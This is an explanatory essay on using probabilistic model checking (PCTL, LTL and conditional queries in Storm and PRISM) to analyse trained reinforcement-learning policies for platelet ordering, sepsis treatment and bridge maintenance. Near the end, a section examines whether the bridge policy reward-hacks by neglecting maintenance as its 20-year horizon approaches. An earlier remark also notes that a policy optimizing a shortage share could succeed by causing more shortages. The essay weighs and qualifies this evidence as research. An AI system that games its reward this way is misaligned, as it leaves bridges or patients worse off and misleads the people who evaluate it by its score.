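The most exact reference is the order an optimal policy would place in the same state, which accounts for age, weekday and everything else in the model. The analyst first has to say what the policy is optimal for. A policy that only minimizes the chance of reaching "empty" is not penalized for waste, so many sensible orders might look small compared with its orders. A policy that minimizes the 5:1 cost is a fairer standard. Several orders may still be equally good in one state, and then only an order below the smallest of them is an under-order. An optimal order is also calculated on the assumption that all later orders will be optimal. If the network orders badly on Mondays,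 the best order on the Friday before may be larger than the optimal policy's.

An optimal policy is available here only because the model is small. Haijema, Hendrix and colleagues, in *Simulation to Discover Structure in Optimal Dynamic Control Policies*, describe the numerical solution as a table of optimal decisions. For the platelet model, that table would need an entry for every state in which someone can order. Haijema, van Dijk and Wal (2017) say in *Blood Platelet Inventory Management* that most practical platelet problems have too many states to solve this way. The model uses four-pool units to reduce the number of states.

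Whichever reference the manager picks, the program can attach the label while it builds the chain, because it has both the state and the order at that point. Repeating a query with a second reference takes little extra work, and a finding of under-ordering that appears with only one reference is less trustworthy.

### What the method requires

The transition probabilities must be known or at least specified. Storm's answers are exact for the model, but the model may be wrong. The platelet demand rates come from a single Dutch region. Cutting demand off at 20 units has little effect, because Wednesday demand would exceed that about once in ten thousand weeks. Assuming that each day's demand is independent of the previous day's may be a more serious simplification. If a bad accident or an outbreak raises demand for several days, the chain will understate how often shortages occur several days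 in a row. The sepsis model's probabilities are estimates from about 17,000 patient records, and those in the bridge study are artificial. Without such a model, one can only sample trajectories.

States and actions must also be discrete. This suits platelets, which come in whole units, but not a valve that can open to any angle. For continuous systems, Bacci and Parker have developed methods that group states into regions, according to the related work section of *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024). Grouping states this way generally gives bounds on a probability instead of an exact value.

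The policy must also be memoryless, because the search queries it only once per state and works only if the policy always takes the same action there. If a policy uses a few facts about the past, such as last week's total order, the modeler can add them to the state, though this makes the chain larger. A recurrent network like the compressor policy's is harder to accommodate because its memory consists of many continuous numbers.

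Randomized policies fit with a small change. If the policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the chain averages over the actions:

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

In an example from Gross and Spieker, an agent moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a particular cell with probability 0.2, so that route contributes 0.06 to the probability of reaching the cell. The original version of COOL-MC avoided this calculation by always using the most probable action. Gross and Spieker compared the two approaches on three small games. The results were the same to the precision reported for reaching the far side of a road (0.7) and for avoiding obstacles (0.84), although in the obstacle game using all the action probabilities took 1,325 seconds instead of 1.5. In a climbing game, the probability of ever being hit by a falling object was 0 with only the most probable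 action and 1 with all the action probabilities. That query had no time limit, so even a rare wrong move could eventually make a collision certain.

Which chain is right depends on how the policy will run. The platelet network was trained with PPO, which normally produces a probability for each action, but Gross analyzes it as a policy that always places the same order in the same state, so the results apply to a blood bank that uses it that way. If the bank's software drew each order at random from the network's probabilities, the manager would need the averaged chain, and each state's action label would have to show the probability of each order.

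## How is "under-orders on trajectories that end in shortage" written as a query?

The manager now has a Markov chain with one label for under-orders and another for shortages, and wants to know how often an under-order comes before a shortage. In plain language, this question leaves open whether a single under-order in three months counts. A high figure also means little until the manager knows how often the policy under-orders when no shortage occurs. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the usual language for such queries, can describe an under-order or a shortage, but it has no single formula for an under-order followed by a shortage.

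### Formulas about states and formulas about trajectories

Hansson and Jonsson set out PCTL in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994). A state formula, Φ, is true or false of a single state. A path formula, φ, is true or false of a whole trajectory. The grammar is short:

Φ ::= true | label | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P∼p[φ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∼ stands for one of the signs <, ≤, ≥ and >. The formula P∼p[φ] holds in a state if the total probability of the trajectories that start there and satisfy φ meets the bound ∼p.

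| Path formula | A trajectory satisfies it if | Platelet example |
|---|---|---|
| X Φ ("next") | Φ holds one step later | X full: the shelves are full at the next step |
| Φ₁ U Φ₂ ("until") | Φ₂ holds at some point, and Φ₁ holds in every state before it | ¬weekend U shortage: the bank runs short before the first weekend |
| F Φ ("eventually") | Φ holds at some point; short for true U Φ | F shortage: the bank runs short sooner or later |
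| G Φ ("always") | Φ holds in every state; its probability is 1 minus that of F ¬Φ | G ¬shortage: the bank never runs short |

A step bound such as F≤200 requires the event within that many steps, which is 100 days in the platelet model.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) uses a threshold in a grid world where some cells are unsafe. The expert's policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%, so P≤0.25[F≤64 unsafe] is true at the start, but P≤0.2[F≤64 unsafe] is false. Most people would rather have the probability than a true-or-false answer, and model checkers accept P=?[φ] to compute it. This form works only for the outermost P, because a P inside a larger formula must be true or false in each state and therefore needs a threshold.

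To evaluate a formula, a model checker starts with the innermost part. It finds the states in which each inner state formula holds and treats the result as a new label, until one path formula is left. Suppose that formula is Φ₁ U Φ₂, and let x(s) be its probability from state s. Then x(s) is 1 where Φ₂ holds. It is 0 where neither formula holds, and also where no permitted path leads to a Φ₂ state. In every other state

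x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

This gives one linear equation for each remaining state, and a solver finds all the values together. With a step bound, the calculation uses the same recursion and special cases as "empty".

In the busy shop with two stock levels, the equations for F shortage are x₃ = 0.7x₃ + 0.3x₁ and x₁ = 0.7x₃ + 0.3, and their only solution is x₃ = x₁ = 1. The shop is certain to run short eventually, because it keeps returning to positions from which it can. The same is true of any bank that keeps operating and always remains vulnerable to a bad week, so asking whether a shortage will ever happen tells us little. A time limit makes the query more informative. The shop has a 27.3% chance of running short within five days. A query can also ask for the average time to an event, as Gross does for order sizes. For the shop, t₃ = 1 + 0.7t₃ + 0.3t₁ and t₁ = 1 + 0.7t₃, so the first shortage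 comes on day 14.4 on average.

### A model of one Thursday

Suppose a blood bank's stock on Thursday morning is normal with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. When stock is normal, the policy places a small order, and the bank later runs short 5% of the time. When stock is low, the policy places a large order, and the bank later runs short 10% of the time. By the manager's reference, the small order is an under-order and the large one is not. Each trajectory ends when a shortage occurs or, if none does, at the end of the week.

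| Stock on Thursday | Order | Shortage later | No shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Small (under-order) | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Thin | Large | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In PCTL, the totals are P=?[F under] = 0.8 and P=?[F shortage] = 0.06. PCTL can also combine labels that apply to the same state. For example, Gross suggests P=?[F (pr_0 ∧ monday)] for the probability that the policy at some point orders nothing on a Monday. An under-order and the shortage after it belong to different states, so ∧ alone can't connect them.

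The formula F (under ∧ F shortage) expresses the right event, which has probability 0.04. The policy under-orders at some point, and the bank runs short at that point or later. But this is not a PCTL formula, because the grammar requires a state formula after the outer F, and "F shortage" is a path formula. Whether it holds depends on how a trajectory continues, and from the state where the policy places the order, some trajectories lead to a shortage and others don't.

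To turn "F shortage" into a state formula, one has to put a P and a threshold around it. The nearest PCTL formula is therefore

P=?[F (under ∧ P≥0.05[F shortage])]

This is the probability of reaching an under-order from which the risk of shortage is at least 5%. After the small order the risk is exactly 5%, so that state qualifies and the answer is 0.8. If the analyst writes "> 0.05" instead of "≥ 0.05", the state no longer qualifies and the answer drops to 0. Neither number is close to 0.04. The answer of 0.8 includes all the weeks in which the policy placed a small order and no shortage followed, because the inner formula depends on the risk at the time of the order, not on what happened afterwards. When a threshold equals a computed value, a rounding error in the last digit can also change the answer from 0.8 to 0. Storm's introductory guide mentions an option for exact arithmetic.

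Nested formulas like this are useful as safety rules. A manager could require that the policy never place an under-order from which the risk of shortage exceeds 10%. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* raises the objection that such thresholds look arbitrary (why 0.5 and not 0.51?) and answers that engineers often derive them from component failure rates. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) trains policies that satisfy nested requirements even during learning. But a rule about risk at the moment of ordering doesn't describe what happened on the trajectories that ended in shortage.

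### Two ways to get the 0.04

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single trajectories and lets temporal operators nest freely, so F (under ∧ F shortage) is an LTL formula. A richer logic, PCTL*, allows a P around any such formula. The PRISM model checker accepts PCTL* properties, and Storm lists LTL as a supported logic. Either program can take P=?[F (under ∧ F shortage)] and should return 0.04.

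The model checker builds the automaton, so the analyst doesn't have to add memory to the model by hand. Three memory states are enough: no under-order yet, an under-order but no shortage since, and a shortage after an under-order. The answer is the probability of reaching the third state.

There is also a way to stay within PCTL, by asking two questions and subtracting:

P=?[F shortage] − P=?[¬under U shortage] = 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04

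The until-query gives the probability of running short without any earlier under-order. Subtracting it from the total probability of shortage gives the probability of a shortage preceded by at least one under-order. Both queries use only operators that appear in Gross's paper, and both can include a step bound. The manager could therefore run them in the current version of COOL-MC once the labels exist.

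The two methods agree here because every trajectory ends at its first shortage. In a chain that continues past a shortage, F (under ∧ F shortage) also includes a trajectory on which the bank runs short, then under-orders, then runs short again. The subtraction leaves that trajectory out, because no under-order came before the first shortage. If the manager wants to know what leads to a first shortage, the simplest approach is to make shortage states final.

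### From a probability to a share

The figure of 0.04 combines how often the bank runs short with how often an under-order came first. A bank that almost never runs short would have a tiny value even if every one of its shortages followed an under-order. To separate the two, one divides by the probability of a shortage. In general, the conditional probability of φ given ψ is

Pr(φ | ψ) = Pr(φ ∧ ψ) / Pr(ψ)

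and it is undefined when ψ has probability 0. In the Thursday model, the conditional path probability of an under-order given a shortage is 0.04/0.06, or 67%. Two thirds of the shortages came after an under-order.

Under-orders are less common in trajectories that end in shortage than in those that don't. The policy places the small order on most Thursdays, and 0.76/0.94, or 81%, of the trajectories without a shortage contain an under-order. A manager who saw only the figure for trajectories that end in shortage might well think the policy had a serious fault and raise the small order.

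Bayes' theorem gives the same comparison in another form:

Pr(under | shortage) / Pr(under) = Pr(shortage | under) / Pr(shortage)

The left side is 0.667/0.8 and the right side is 0.05/0.06, and both equal 0.83. So the share of under-orders among shortages exceeds their overall share only if the risk of shortage after an under-order exceeds the average risk. Here the risk after an under-order is 5%, which is below the average of 6%.

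These figures also don't show that the small order is harmless. The policy places it when stock is normal, and normal stock itself protects against a shortage. Whether a larger order on those same Thursdays would have prevented some shortages is a question about a changed policy, which these figures can't settle. The comparison does show that 67% on its own is no evidence of a tendency to under-order before shortages. Anyone who reports such a share should also report the corresponding share for trajectories without a shortage. This takes almost no extra work, because all the numbers follow from the 0.8, 0.06 and 0.04 that the manager already has.

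### Conditional probabilities in logic and in software

Andrés and van Rossum (2008), in *Conditional Probabilities over Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, added conditional probability to PCTL itself. Their logic, cpCTL, has formulas such as P≤a[φ | ψ], which holds if the probability of φ given ψ is at most a. (The CPCTL of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is a different language, in which the first C stands for "continuing" and there are no conditional probabilities.) Their motivating examples include the probability that the dykes break given heavy rain, and the probability that Alice sent a message given the traffic an intruder observed. In his thesis, *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011), Andrés describes cpCTL as, to the best of his knowledge, the first temporal logic with conditional probabilities. The manager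 could use it to write P≤0.5[F under | F shortage], "at most half of the shortages involve an under-order", which is false in the Thursday model.

Checking such a formula on a Markov chain means computing the quotient above. The numerator needs more than PCTL, because "F under and F shortage" joins two path formulas, and PCTL's grammar allows ∧ only between state formulas. Standard methods for LTL and PCTL* can compute it.

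Current tools support conditional queries, though the notation has traps. Storm's documentation gives the form P=? [ F a || F b ], where the double bar means "given", not "or" as in many programming languages. For the manager this becomes

P=? [ F "under" || F "shortage" ]

Any trajectory that reaches both labels, in either order, satisfies the query. If the chain continues after the shortage and the policy tends to under-order the following week, those later orders raise the figure. Making shortage states final solves this too.

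PRISM's manual writes a conditional probability as one query divided by another. Its example is P=? [ F fail_A ] / P=? [ F any_fail ], the probability that component A fails given that some component does. This works because a failure of A is always a failure of some component, so the numerator already includes the condition. Copying the pattern for under-orders and shortages would give 0.8/0.06, or about 13, which can't be a probability. The numerator has to be the probability of the joint event, F (under ∧ F shortage).

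Märcker, Baier and colleagues (2017), in *Computing Conditional Probabilities*, built a version of PRISM that accepts LTL formulas for both the event and the condition. It is available as a separate download in their supplementary materials. According to their slides, the plain quotient method works on Markov chains when neither event has a time limit. The subtraction doesn't have this restriction, because the model checker evaluates each of its PCTL queries separately.

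Gross proposes the under-ordering query but reports no answer to it. Storm could probably have computed one, since its guide shows a conditional query running in version 1.0.0 and Gross used version 1.7.0.

### A chain that contains only the bad weeks

A single share is often just the beginning. Having learned that 67% of shortages follow an under-order, the manager may want to know what stock usually looked like two days before, or how many under-orders a bad week contains. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Conditional Probabilities in Markovian Models Efficiently*, found a way to answer all such questions together. (This is Christel Baier, not the Baier of the overviews on explaining sequential decisions.) Their method changes the transition probabilities so that the new chain produces only trajectories that meet the condition, in the right proportions. Up to the shortage,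 the new probability of moving from s to v is

P(s, v) · Pr_v(F shortage) / Pr_s(F shortage)

where the subscript marks the state from which the probability is taken. A move becomes more likely if it leads somewhere riskier. In the Thursday model, the move to normal stock gets 0.8 × 0.05/0.06 = 0.67, and the move to thin stock gets 0.2 × 0.10/0.06 = 0.33. After either order, a shortage follows with certainty. The probability of an under-order in this chain is simply 0.67, with no division at the end, and any other query put to it is automatically about weeks that end in shortage.

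The same method with "no shortage" as the condition gives a chain of good weeks, in which normal stock has probability 0.8 × 0.95/0.94 = 0.81. The manager can run every query on both chains and compare the results.

Baier, Klein and colleagues tested the method on a model of a file-transfer protocol with 18,701 states. Three conditional queries took 24.7, 18.7 and 11.7 seconds, compared with 58.7, 39.2 and 14.9 seconds using the quotient. The new chain depends only on the condition, so an analyst with many questions about the same bad weeks would need to build it only once. Either method should be fast enough for a chain as small as the platelet policy's.

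### When the policy is still open

All of this assumes a fixed policy. If some choices are still open, one can ask for the largest conditional probability under any policy. The same method gives bounds when part of the environment has no known probabilities, because the analyst can treat the unknown part as a choice.

The problem is harder because the policy affects both the numerator and the denominator. The policy that maximizes the numerator may not minimize the denominator, so dividing one optimum by the other can give the wrong answer. Andrés and van Rossum also found that the best choice in one branch can depend on what happens in other branches, and that the best policy may need to remember whether certain events have happened. Their algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

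Baier, Klein and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time by sending every trajectory that fails the condition back to the start. In the Thursday model, let x be the probability that the process eventually reaches a shortage by way of an under-order. Then x = 0.04 + 0.94x, because 94% of attempts restart, and so x = 0.04/0.06, as before. When choices are still open, an ordinary method for maximizing the probability of reaching a state can now find the maximum conditional probability.

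The restarts fill the model with loops, which slow down the usual solvers. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid them by guessing a value λ and computing the largest possible value of

Pr(under and shortage) − λ · Pr(shortage)

If the result is positive, some policy has a conditional probability above λ, so the next guess for λ is higher, and if the result is negative, the next guess is lower. For the fixed Thursday policy, the expression is 0.04 − 0.06λ, which changes sign at λ = 2/3. On the benchmarks tested, the method was up to several orders of magnitude faster than restarting.

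A manager should be careful about optimizing such a share, because a policy trained to reduce it could succeed by running short more often for other reasons. Suppose the risk of a shortage after thin stock rose from 10% to 50%. Shortages would more than double, from 6% to 14%, but the share that followed an under-order would fall from 67% to 0.04/0.14, or 29%.

### Ever, always or mostly

Each Thursday trajectory contains one order, so there is no need to decide how many under-orders make a pattern. That decision matters a great deal when trajectories span several weeks. Gross writes that a policy "consistently orders too few units" before a stockout, which suggests more than one under-order.

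Suppose a policy places five orders before a shortage, and each is independently an under-order with probability 0.6. At least one order is an under-order in 99% of these trajectories, at least three are in 68%, and all five are in 8%. An analyst could therefore describe the same behavior as nearly universal or as rare, depending on how many under-orders the query requires.

The subtraction measures whether the policy ever under-orders, which stops being informative over a long period. If a policy under-orders on one weekday in twenty, regardless of stock, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in 14 weeks, or 70 orders.

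Comparing trajectories of different lengths adds a bias. Under the same policy, a trajectory that ends in shortage after ten orders has a 40% chance of containing an under-order, while one that gets through all 70 orders without a shortage has a 97% chance. Under-orders have nothing to do with the shortages here, but they seem to protect the bank because longer trajectories have more orders in which one can occur. The comparison is fair only over windows of equal length. The manager could compare the five orders before each shortage with five consecutive orders, ending on the same weekday, from trajectories without one.

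A window also matches the mechanism better, because with a shelf life of five days, an under-order in March can hardly explain a shortage in May. One way to build the window is to count the orders since the last under-order, cap the count at five, and label the shortages that occur while the count is below the cap. Where the software accepts a step bound inside the formula, another option is F (under ∧ F≤6 shortage), which requires a shortage within six steps, or three days, of the under-order.

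"Always" is easier to express than "ever". Let the label "adequate" mark the states in which the policy places an order that reaches the reference. The ordinary PCTL path formula ¬adequate U shortage then describes trajectories with no adequate order before the first shortage. Dividing its probability by that of F shortage gives the share of shortage trajectories that fit this description, because every trajectory that satisfies the until-formula also reaches a shortage. Weekends and demand phases don't interfere, since they carry neither label. A shortage that occurs before the policy has placed any order also satisfies the formula, so the analyst should start the count late enough to exclude such cases. "Always" is also strict, since a single adequate order before the shortage removes a trajectory from the count, even if the bank under-ordered on every other day.

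"Mostly" is probably closest to what the manager means, and it requires counting. No combination of "until" and "next" can keep a running total over a trajectory of arbitrary length, but counting is possible within a fixed window. Checking whether at least three of the last five orders were under-orders requires each state to record which of them were, and there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. The chain would grow from 5,209 states to at most 166,688, well below the million-state chain that Storm has checked on a laptop.

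An average needs no cutoff. If each under-order in the window is given a reward of 1, the expected reward given a shortage is the average number of under-orders among the five orders before it. The PRISM extension by Baier, Klein and colleagues computes such conditional averages. The average hides how unevenly the under-orders are spread, so it doesn't replace the shares.

### Reading a published until-query

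Gross's platelet study includes one query about how a trajectory reaches its end. It concerns the label "empty", a morning with nothing on the shelf, which is not the same as a shortage. The query asks how likely stock is to stay at 5 units or more until it is empty:

P=?[(stock ≥ 5) U≤200 empty] = 0.015

The probability of reaching "empty" at all within the same 200 steps is 0.029. Gross concludes from these two numbers that roughly half of all stockouts follow a gradual decline through a low-stock zone, which would give a human operator time to step in, and that the rest come without warning.

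The until-formula is stricter than that reading. It requires a stock of at least 5 in every state from the beginning of the trajectory, not just in the days before the shelf is empty. Suppose stock dips to 4 on day 10, recovers the next morning, stays high for weeks, and then drops from 8 to 0 on day 90. The final drop is sudden, but the dip on day 10 excludes the trajectory from the 0.015. Gross's reading counts it as a gradual decline, even though the dip came 80 days before the shortage, too early to be a useful warning.

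So the share of sudden collapses is at least 0.015/0.029, or about half, and it could be much higher. The remaining 0.014 is the probability that stock dips below 5 at any time before the bank's first empty morning. This is another "ever" question over up to 100 days, so it has the same weakness as "ever under-ordered".

A query for sudden collapses must refer to the state just before the empty one: F (stock ≥ 5 ∧ X empty). In the platelet model, the state before an empty morning is the previous day's demand phase, which has that day's stock, so X ("next") covers the right interval. But "X empty" is a path formula inside another path formula, so the query needs LTL or a flag that records whether yesterday's stock was at least 5. The PCTL version, which replaces "X empty" with P>0[X empty], would include every trajectory that passes through a state from which a collapse is possible, even if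 none occurs.

Even the corrected query would not show why the shelf emptied. Gross describes the sudden cases as single spikes in demand, but in the printed model old stock can also expire all at once. For example, if the bank has six units that expire tonight and none on order, and only one patient needs a unit, the other five go to waste and the shelf is empty the next morning. To tell this apart from a spike, the analyst would need a label for demand or for expiry.

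The definition of "until" matters too. The usual definition requires the condition on the left to hold only before the final state, but the one Hamel-De le Court and colleagues print requires it in the final state as well. Under that version, Gross's query would return 0 whatever the policy did, because stock cannot be at least 5 and zero at once.

The claim about early warning also lacks a base rate. If stock often falls below 5 units and recovers without trouble, an operator who responded to every dip would mostly face false alarms. The query P=?[G≤200 (stock ≥ 5)] would give the probability that stock never dips in 100 days. Subtracting that result and the 0.029 from 1 would give the probability of a dip with no empty morning, which the operator could compare with the 0.014.

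## What have such queries revealed about trained policies?

Gross published COOL-MC analyses of three trained policies in 2026. One orders platelets, one treats patients with sepsis, and one maintains three bridges. The queries show how often each policy reaches a good or bad outcome and which actions it takes along the way. For the platelet policy, they also show how soon it reaches an outcome. None of the queries links an action to a later failure on the same trajectory.

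### How often the policies fail

| Policy | Event | Trained policy | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets, 100 days | Stock reaches zero ("empty") | 2.9% | 3 in 10 billion |
| | Stock reaches its maximum ("full") | 1.05% | 0 |
| Sepsis | Patient survives | 87.51% | 87.51% |
| Bridges, 20 years | A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0 |
| | A bridge becomes critical | 11.9% | 0 |
| | A bridge becomes poor | 36.2% | 0 |
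| | The maintenance budget reaches zero | 1 in a million | 0 |

The platelet figures depend on the time limit. Gross recomputed the risk of "empty" for limits from 150 to 400 steps, and each extra 25 steps raised it by 11.2% on average. A constant daily risk would give an average rise of about 10%, so the risk seems to build up fairly steadily. At that rate, the bank has roughly a 10% chance of an empty morning in a year.

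Nobody could work this out from the average reward. The best average during training was −47.13, apparently summed over a 100-day run, which could mean 47 expired units or a shortage of about nine units. The query isolates one kind of bad event, although asking about "empty" misses many shortages.

The query about "full" is less informative. Gross treats a full inventory as a sign of potential waste, but units could expire every week without the inventory ever being full. In the printed model, stock reaches 30 units only if the policy orders up to the limit and nobody needs a platelet that day.

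The optimal values also need careful interpretation, because Storm computed each one for a single aim. A policy that never orders anything would never fill the shelves, so an optimum of zero for "full" is easy to reach. A bad policy can even do very well on both queries. If the bank ordered up to 29 units every weekday, it would never be full and almost never empty, but it would throw away many units. The near-zero optima therefore don't show that the trained policy is far from the best balance between shortage and waste. Showing that would require the shortages and waste of a policy that minimizes the 5:1 cost.

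The sepsis policy differs because its reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the survival probability, apart from discounting. The outcome query measures the same probability, but computes it exactly for the model instead of estimating it from simulated patients.

That value, 0.8751, equals the highest survival probability that any policy can reach in the model. Choudhary and colleagues derived the model from about 17,000 patient records and published it as a benchmark in 2024. Gross encoded it in PRISM, with 717 states. However, the training relied on the optimal policy. The network first learned to copy that policy. Then, during reinforcement learning, a filter (called a shield) replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The query is a useful check that confirms the training worked, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning found a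 good treatment by itself.

The lowest possible survival probability is 0.633, under a policy that picks the treatment most likely to kill the patient. Gross concludes from the gap of 24 percentage points that treatment matters substantially. But no hospital would use such a policy, so survival under the treatment that the recorded patients received would be a more useful comparison.

Some of the other bounds in the sepsis study are easy to misread. For example, under every policy, at least 5.04% of patients die without ever entering a state with a high organ-failure score. Gross describes this as the result under the most favorable policy, but a policy can lower this number by making patients sicker before they die, since a patient who passes through a high-score state no longer counts. The minimum is correct for the model, but the policy that attains it may be very bad for patients.

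The bridge policy has to manage a budget as well as keep bridges safe. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and each year the policy chooses nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge. These cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units, and the budget is 10 units for every four years. For each year in which no bridge fails, the policy earns 1 minus a twelfth of what it spent. The average reward therefore reflects both spending and survival, and a collapse in year 18 barely lowers it because the run is nearly over. Gross reports the failure probability separately, which an engineer would want to know. The three condition queries together also show roughly how bridges decline: about a third of the runs that reach poor condition go on to critical, and about 30% of those end in failure.

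### Which actions the policies take

For the platelet policy, Gross computed the expected number of steps until the first order of each size:

T=?[F pr_14]

This gives the average wait until the policy first orders 14 units. Most of the 31 order sizes appear fairly soon. The wait for an order of 19 units is about 400 million steps, or more than half a million years, so in practice the policy never places it. Gross concludes that the policy has a diverse replenishment strategy.

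The expected waits don't show how often the policy uses each order size. A size that it always orders on the first day and never again has an expected wait of zero. A very simple rule also produces a variety of sizes. A manager who always restocks to 20 units orders 3 when stock is 17 and 12 when stock is 8. To tell whether the network does anything more elaborate, one would have to compare its orders across days with the same total stock.

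The paper's experiments section lists seven order sizes with an infinite expected time, but its discussion mentions six that the policy never selects. This may be a slip, or the policy may sometimes place the seventh order. An expected time is infinite whenever there is any chance that the event never happens, so it would be infinite for an order that the policy places only in the first few days, and only when early demand is unusual. The query P=?[F pr_k] would show which explanation is right, because it returns 0 only for an order that the policy never places.

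In the sepsis study, Gross labeled each state with the doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), each on a five-level scale. At some point, the policy gives 54.1% of patients maximum fluids without vasopressors, and 10.3% maximum doses of both.

The policy assigns maximum fluids alone to only 20.4% of the states. It assigns the double maximum to only 2.8% of the states, although one patient in ten receives it.

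Action queries also distinguish between policies that earn the same reward. In some states several treatments are equally good for survival, and the reward does not penalize giving drugs. Two policies could therefore both reach 0.8751 while one gave maximum fluids to far fewer patients, and doctors might well prefer that one.

Another query measures how many patients survive without any treatment:

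P=?[fl0_vp0 U survived] = 0.2159

21.6% of all patients survive on a path where the policy never gives fluids or vasopressors. They make up about a quarter of the survivors. The query doesn't count patients who go untreated and die, so 21.6% is not the survival rate among the untreated. Deaths of all kinds come to 12.5%, so that rate could be anything from 63% to 100%. A second query, P=?[fl0_vp0 U died], would provide the figure needed to calculate the exact rate.

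The bridge policy's most common action, chosen in 33.6% of its states, is minor maintenance on two bridges and major maintenance on the third. It never chooses to do nothing on all three bridges, which Gross takes as confirmation that the policy always performs some maintenance.

That conclusion may be wrong, because the label shows the network's choice even when that choice exceeds the remaining budget and the simulator substitutes another action. The most common choice costs 4 units, so the budget covers it at most twice in four years. In the paper's notation, the substitute is a0_0_0, which means doing nothing on all three bridges.

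Suppose the network chooses its favorite action every year. It spends 4 units, then another 4, and has 2 left. The next request is too expensive, so nothing happens to any bridge that year. The budget stays at 2 and never reaches zero. The chance of an empty budget, about one in a million, is therefore what one would expect from a careful spender, but also from a network that keeps asking for repairs it can't afford. Gross assumes the former. One query would help to decide:

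P=?[F (a1_1_2 ∧ budget ≤ 3)]

This is the probability that the network at some point chooses its favorite action with too little money left.

### Does the bridge policy game its time horizon?

The most striking result in the bridge study comes from changing the year the policy observes, which runs from 0 to 20. Gross replaced the true year with the matching year of the last budget cycle, so that years 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 all appeared as 16, years 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 as 17, and so on. The bridges aged as before, but the probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.54%.

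Gross reads this as reward hacking, meaning the policy earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. Failures after year 20 don't reduce the policy's reward, so it has an incentive to save on maintenance as year 20 approaches.

The incentive does exist. Without maintenance, a bridge loses at most one condition level a year, so if all three bridges are at level 4 or better in year 16, none can fail before year 20. The move into year 20 earns no reward whatever the policy does. Doing nothing on all three bridges in years 16 to 18 therefore earns the most reward, because repairs would only add cost.

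But the network never chooses to do nothing on all three bridges in any year. At least 64% of trajectories never include a bridge in poor condition (level 4 or below), and on those trajectories doing nothing would have been the best choice for three years. If the policy is exploiting the horizon, it does so only partly and misses easy reward.

Gross notes in passing that the other budget cycles give the same result as the baseline, and this control makes the finding about the last cycle more convincing. Presumably, the failure probability stays at 3.55% when the policy observes the years of an earlier cycle throughout. If so, a false year isn't harmful in itself, and something specific to the last cycle makes the policy's choices riskier.

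The same control suggests that these choices do little harm within the 20 years. When the policy always observes an early cycle, it acts in the real last cycle as it would have acted earlier. If its usual last-cycle behavior were causing failures before year 20, this change should have reduced them. The 7.54% comes from repeating the last cycle five times in a row, which never happens in normal use.

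The test also doesn't measure maintenance. Failures would rise if the policy spent less, but also if it spent the same amount on the wrong bridge or requested repairs so expensive that the simulator substituted doing nothing. Comparing average spending in the last cycle with spending in earlier cycles, for bridges in the same condition, would test the reading that the policy spent less. Another useful query is the probability that a bridge is in poor condition at year 20, since whoever takes over the bridges would bear the cost of any neglect.

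The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the policy acts differently when it observes the last budget cycle, and that its choices there would be dangerous if it kept making them. Whether this is "reward hacking" depends partly on the designer's aims. A reward that ignores everything after year 20 favors neglect near the end, so even a perfect optimizer would neglect the bridges then. The usual remedy would be to add a reward for the bridges' condition in the final year.

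A similar test of the four-year cycle is much weaker. Gross fixed the observed position in the cycle at each of its four values and found that the chance of an empty budget ranged from 0.14 to 4.9 in a million. He infers that the policy spends most cautiously at the start of a cycle. But all four probabilities are tiny, and a balance of exactly zero is a poor measure of spending.

### The under-ordering question has no published answer

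Gross raises the question of under-ordering before a stockout in the introduction to the platelet study, but reports no such query in the experiments. The only results on actions are the first-use times and one test that replaces orders of 14 units with orders of 6. Gross says in the overview of the experiments that they will include an analysis of "combined labeling", but reports no query that combines an order with a later shortage. Gross also reports no result for the simpler example from the methods section, the chance of ordering nothing on a Monday.

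The sepsis study has a similar gap. Gross says the method can compute the probability that the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but does not report it. Computing it would require only a label for low blood pressure and the existing action labels.

The under-ordering query needs more preparation, since the model must remember earlier orders and distinguish a shortage from an empty shelf. Suppose the analyst has added two labels:

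- "short" marks a morning that follows a day on which demand exceeded stock.
- "often_under" marks a morning when at least three of the last five orders that could have helped on the previous day were under-orders.

The second label has to exclude the order placed on the day of the shortage, because that order arrived too late. The analyst also has to choose a reference order and let the chain continue after a shortage.

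To compare like with like, take a single day, the Monday of the tenth week. If the run begins on a Monday morning, the result of that day's demand is visible at step 128. The share of shortages that follow frequent under-ordering is then

P=?[F[128,128] (short ∧ often_under)] / P=?[F[128,128] short]

where the bound [128,128] restricts the event to that one step, an extension of the usual step bound that PRISM accepts. The matching share for Mondays without a shortage is

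P=?[F[128,128] (¬short ∧ often_under)] / P=?[F[128,128] ¬short]

If the first share is much higher than the second, the manager has good reason to look closely at those orders. The analyst should repeat the comparison for other weekdays, because a policy may order well for Wednesdays and badly for Mondays.

In the published numbers, the most cautious policy almost never reaches "empty", so ordering differently could have avoided nearly all of the trained policy's 2.9%. But the cautious policy can ignore waste, so this doesn't establish that the trained policy under-orders in the manager's sense.

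### How far the results reach

The three studies share one author and one tool, and each examines a single trained network. The bridge study used one random seed, and the others report no repeated training runs. Another network trained the same way might never order 14 units, or might ignore the year, so the findings can't show how common such behavior is.

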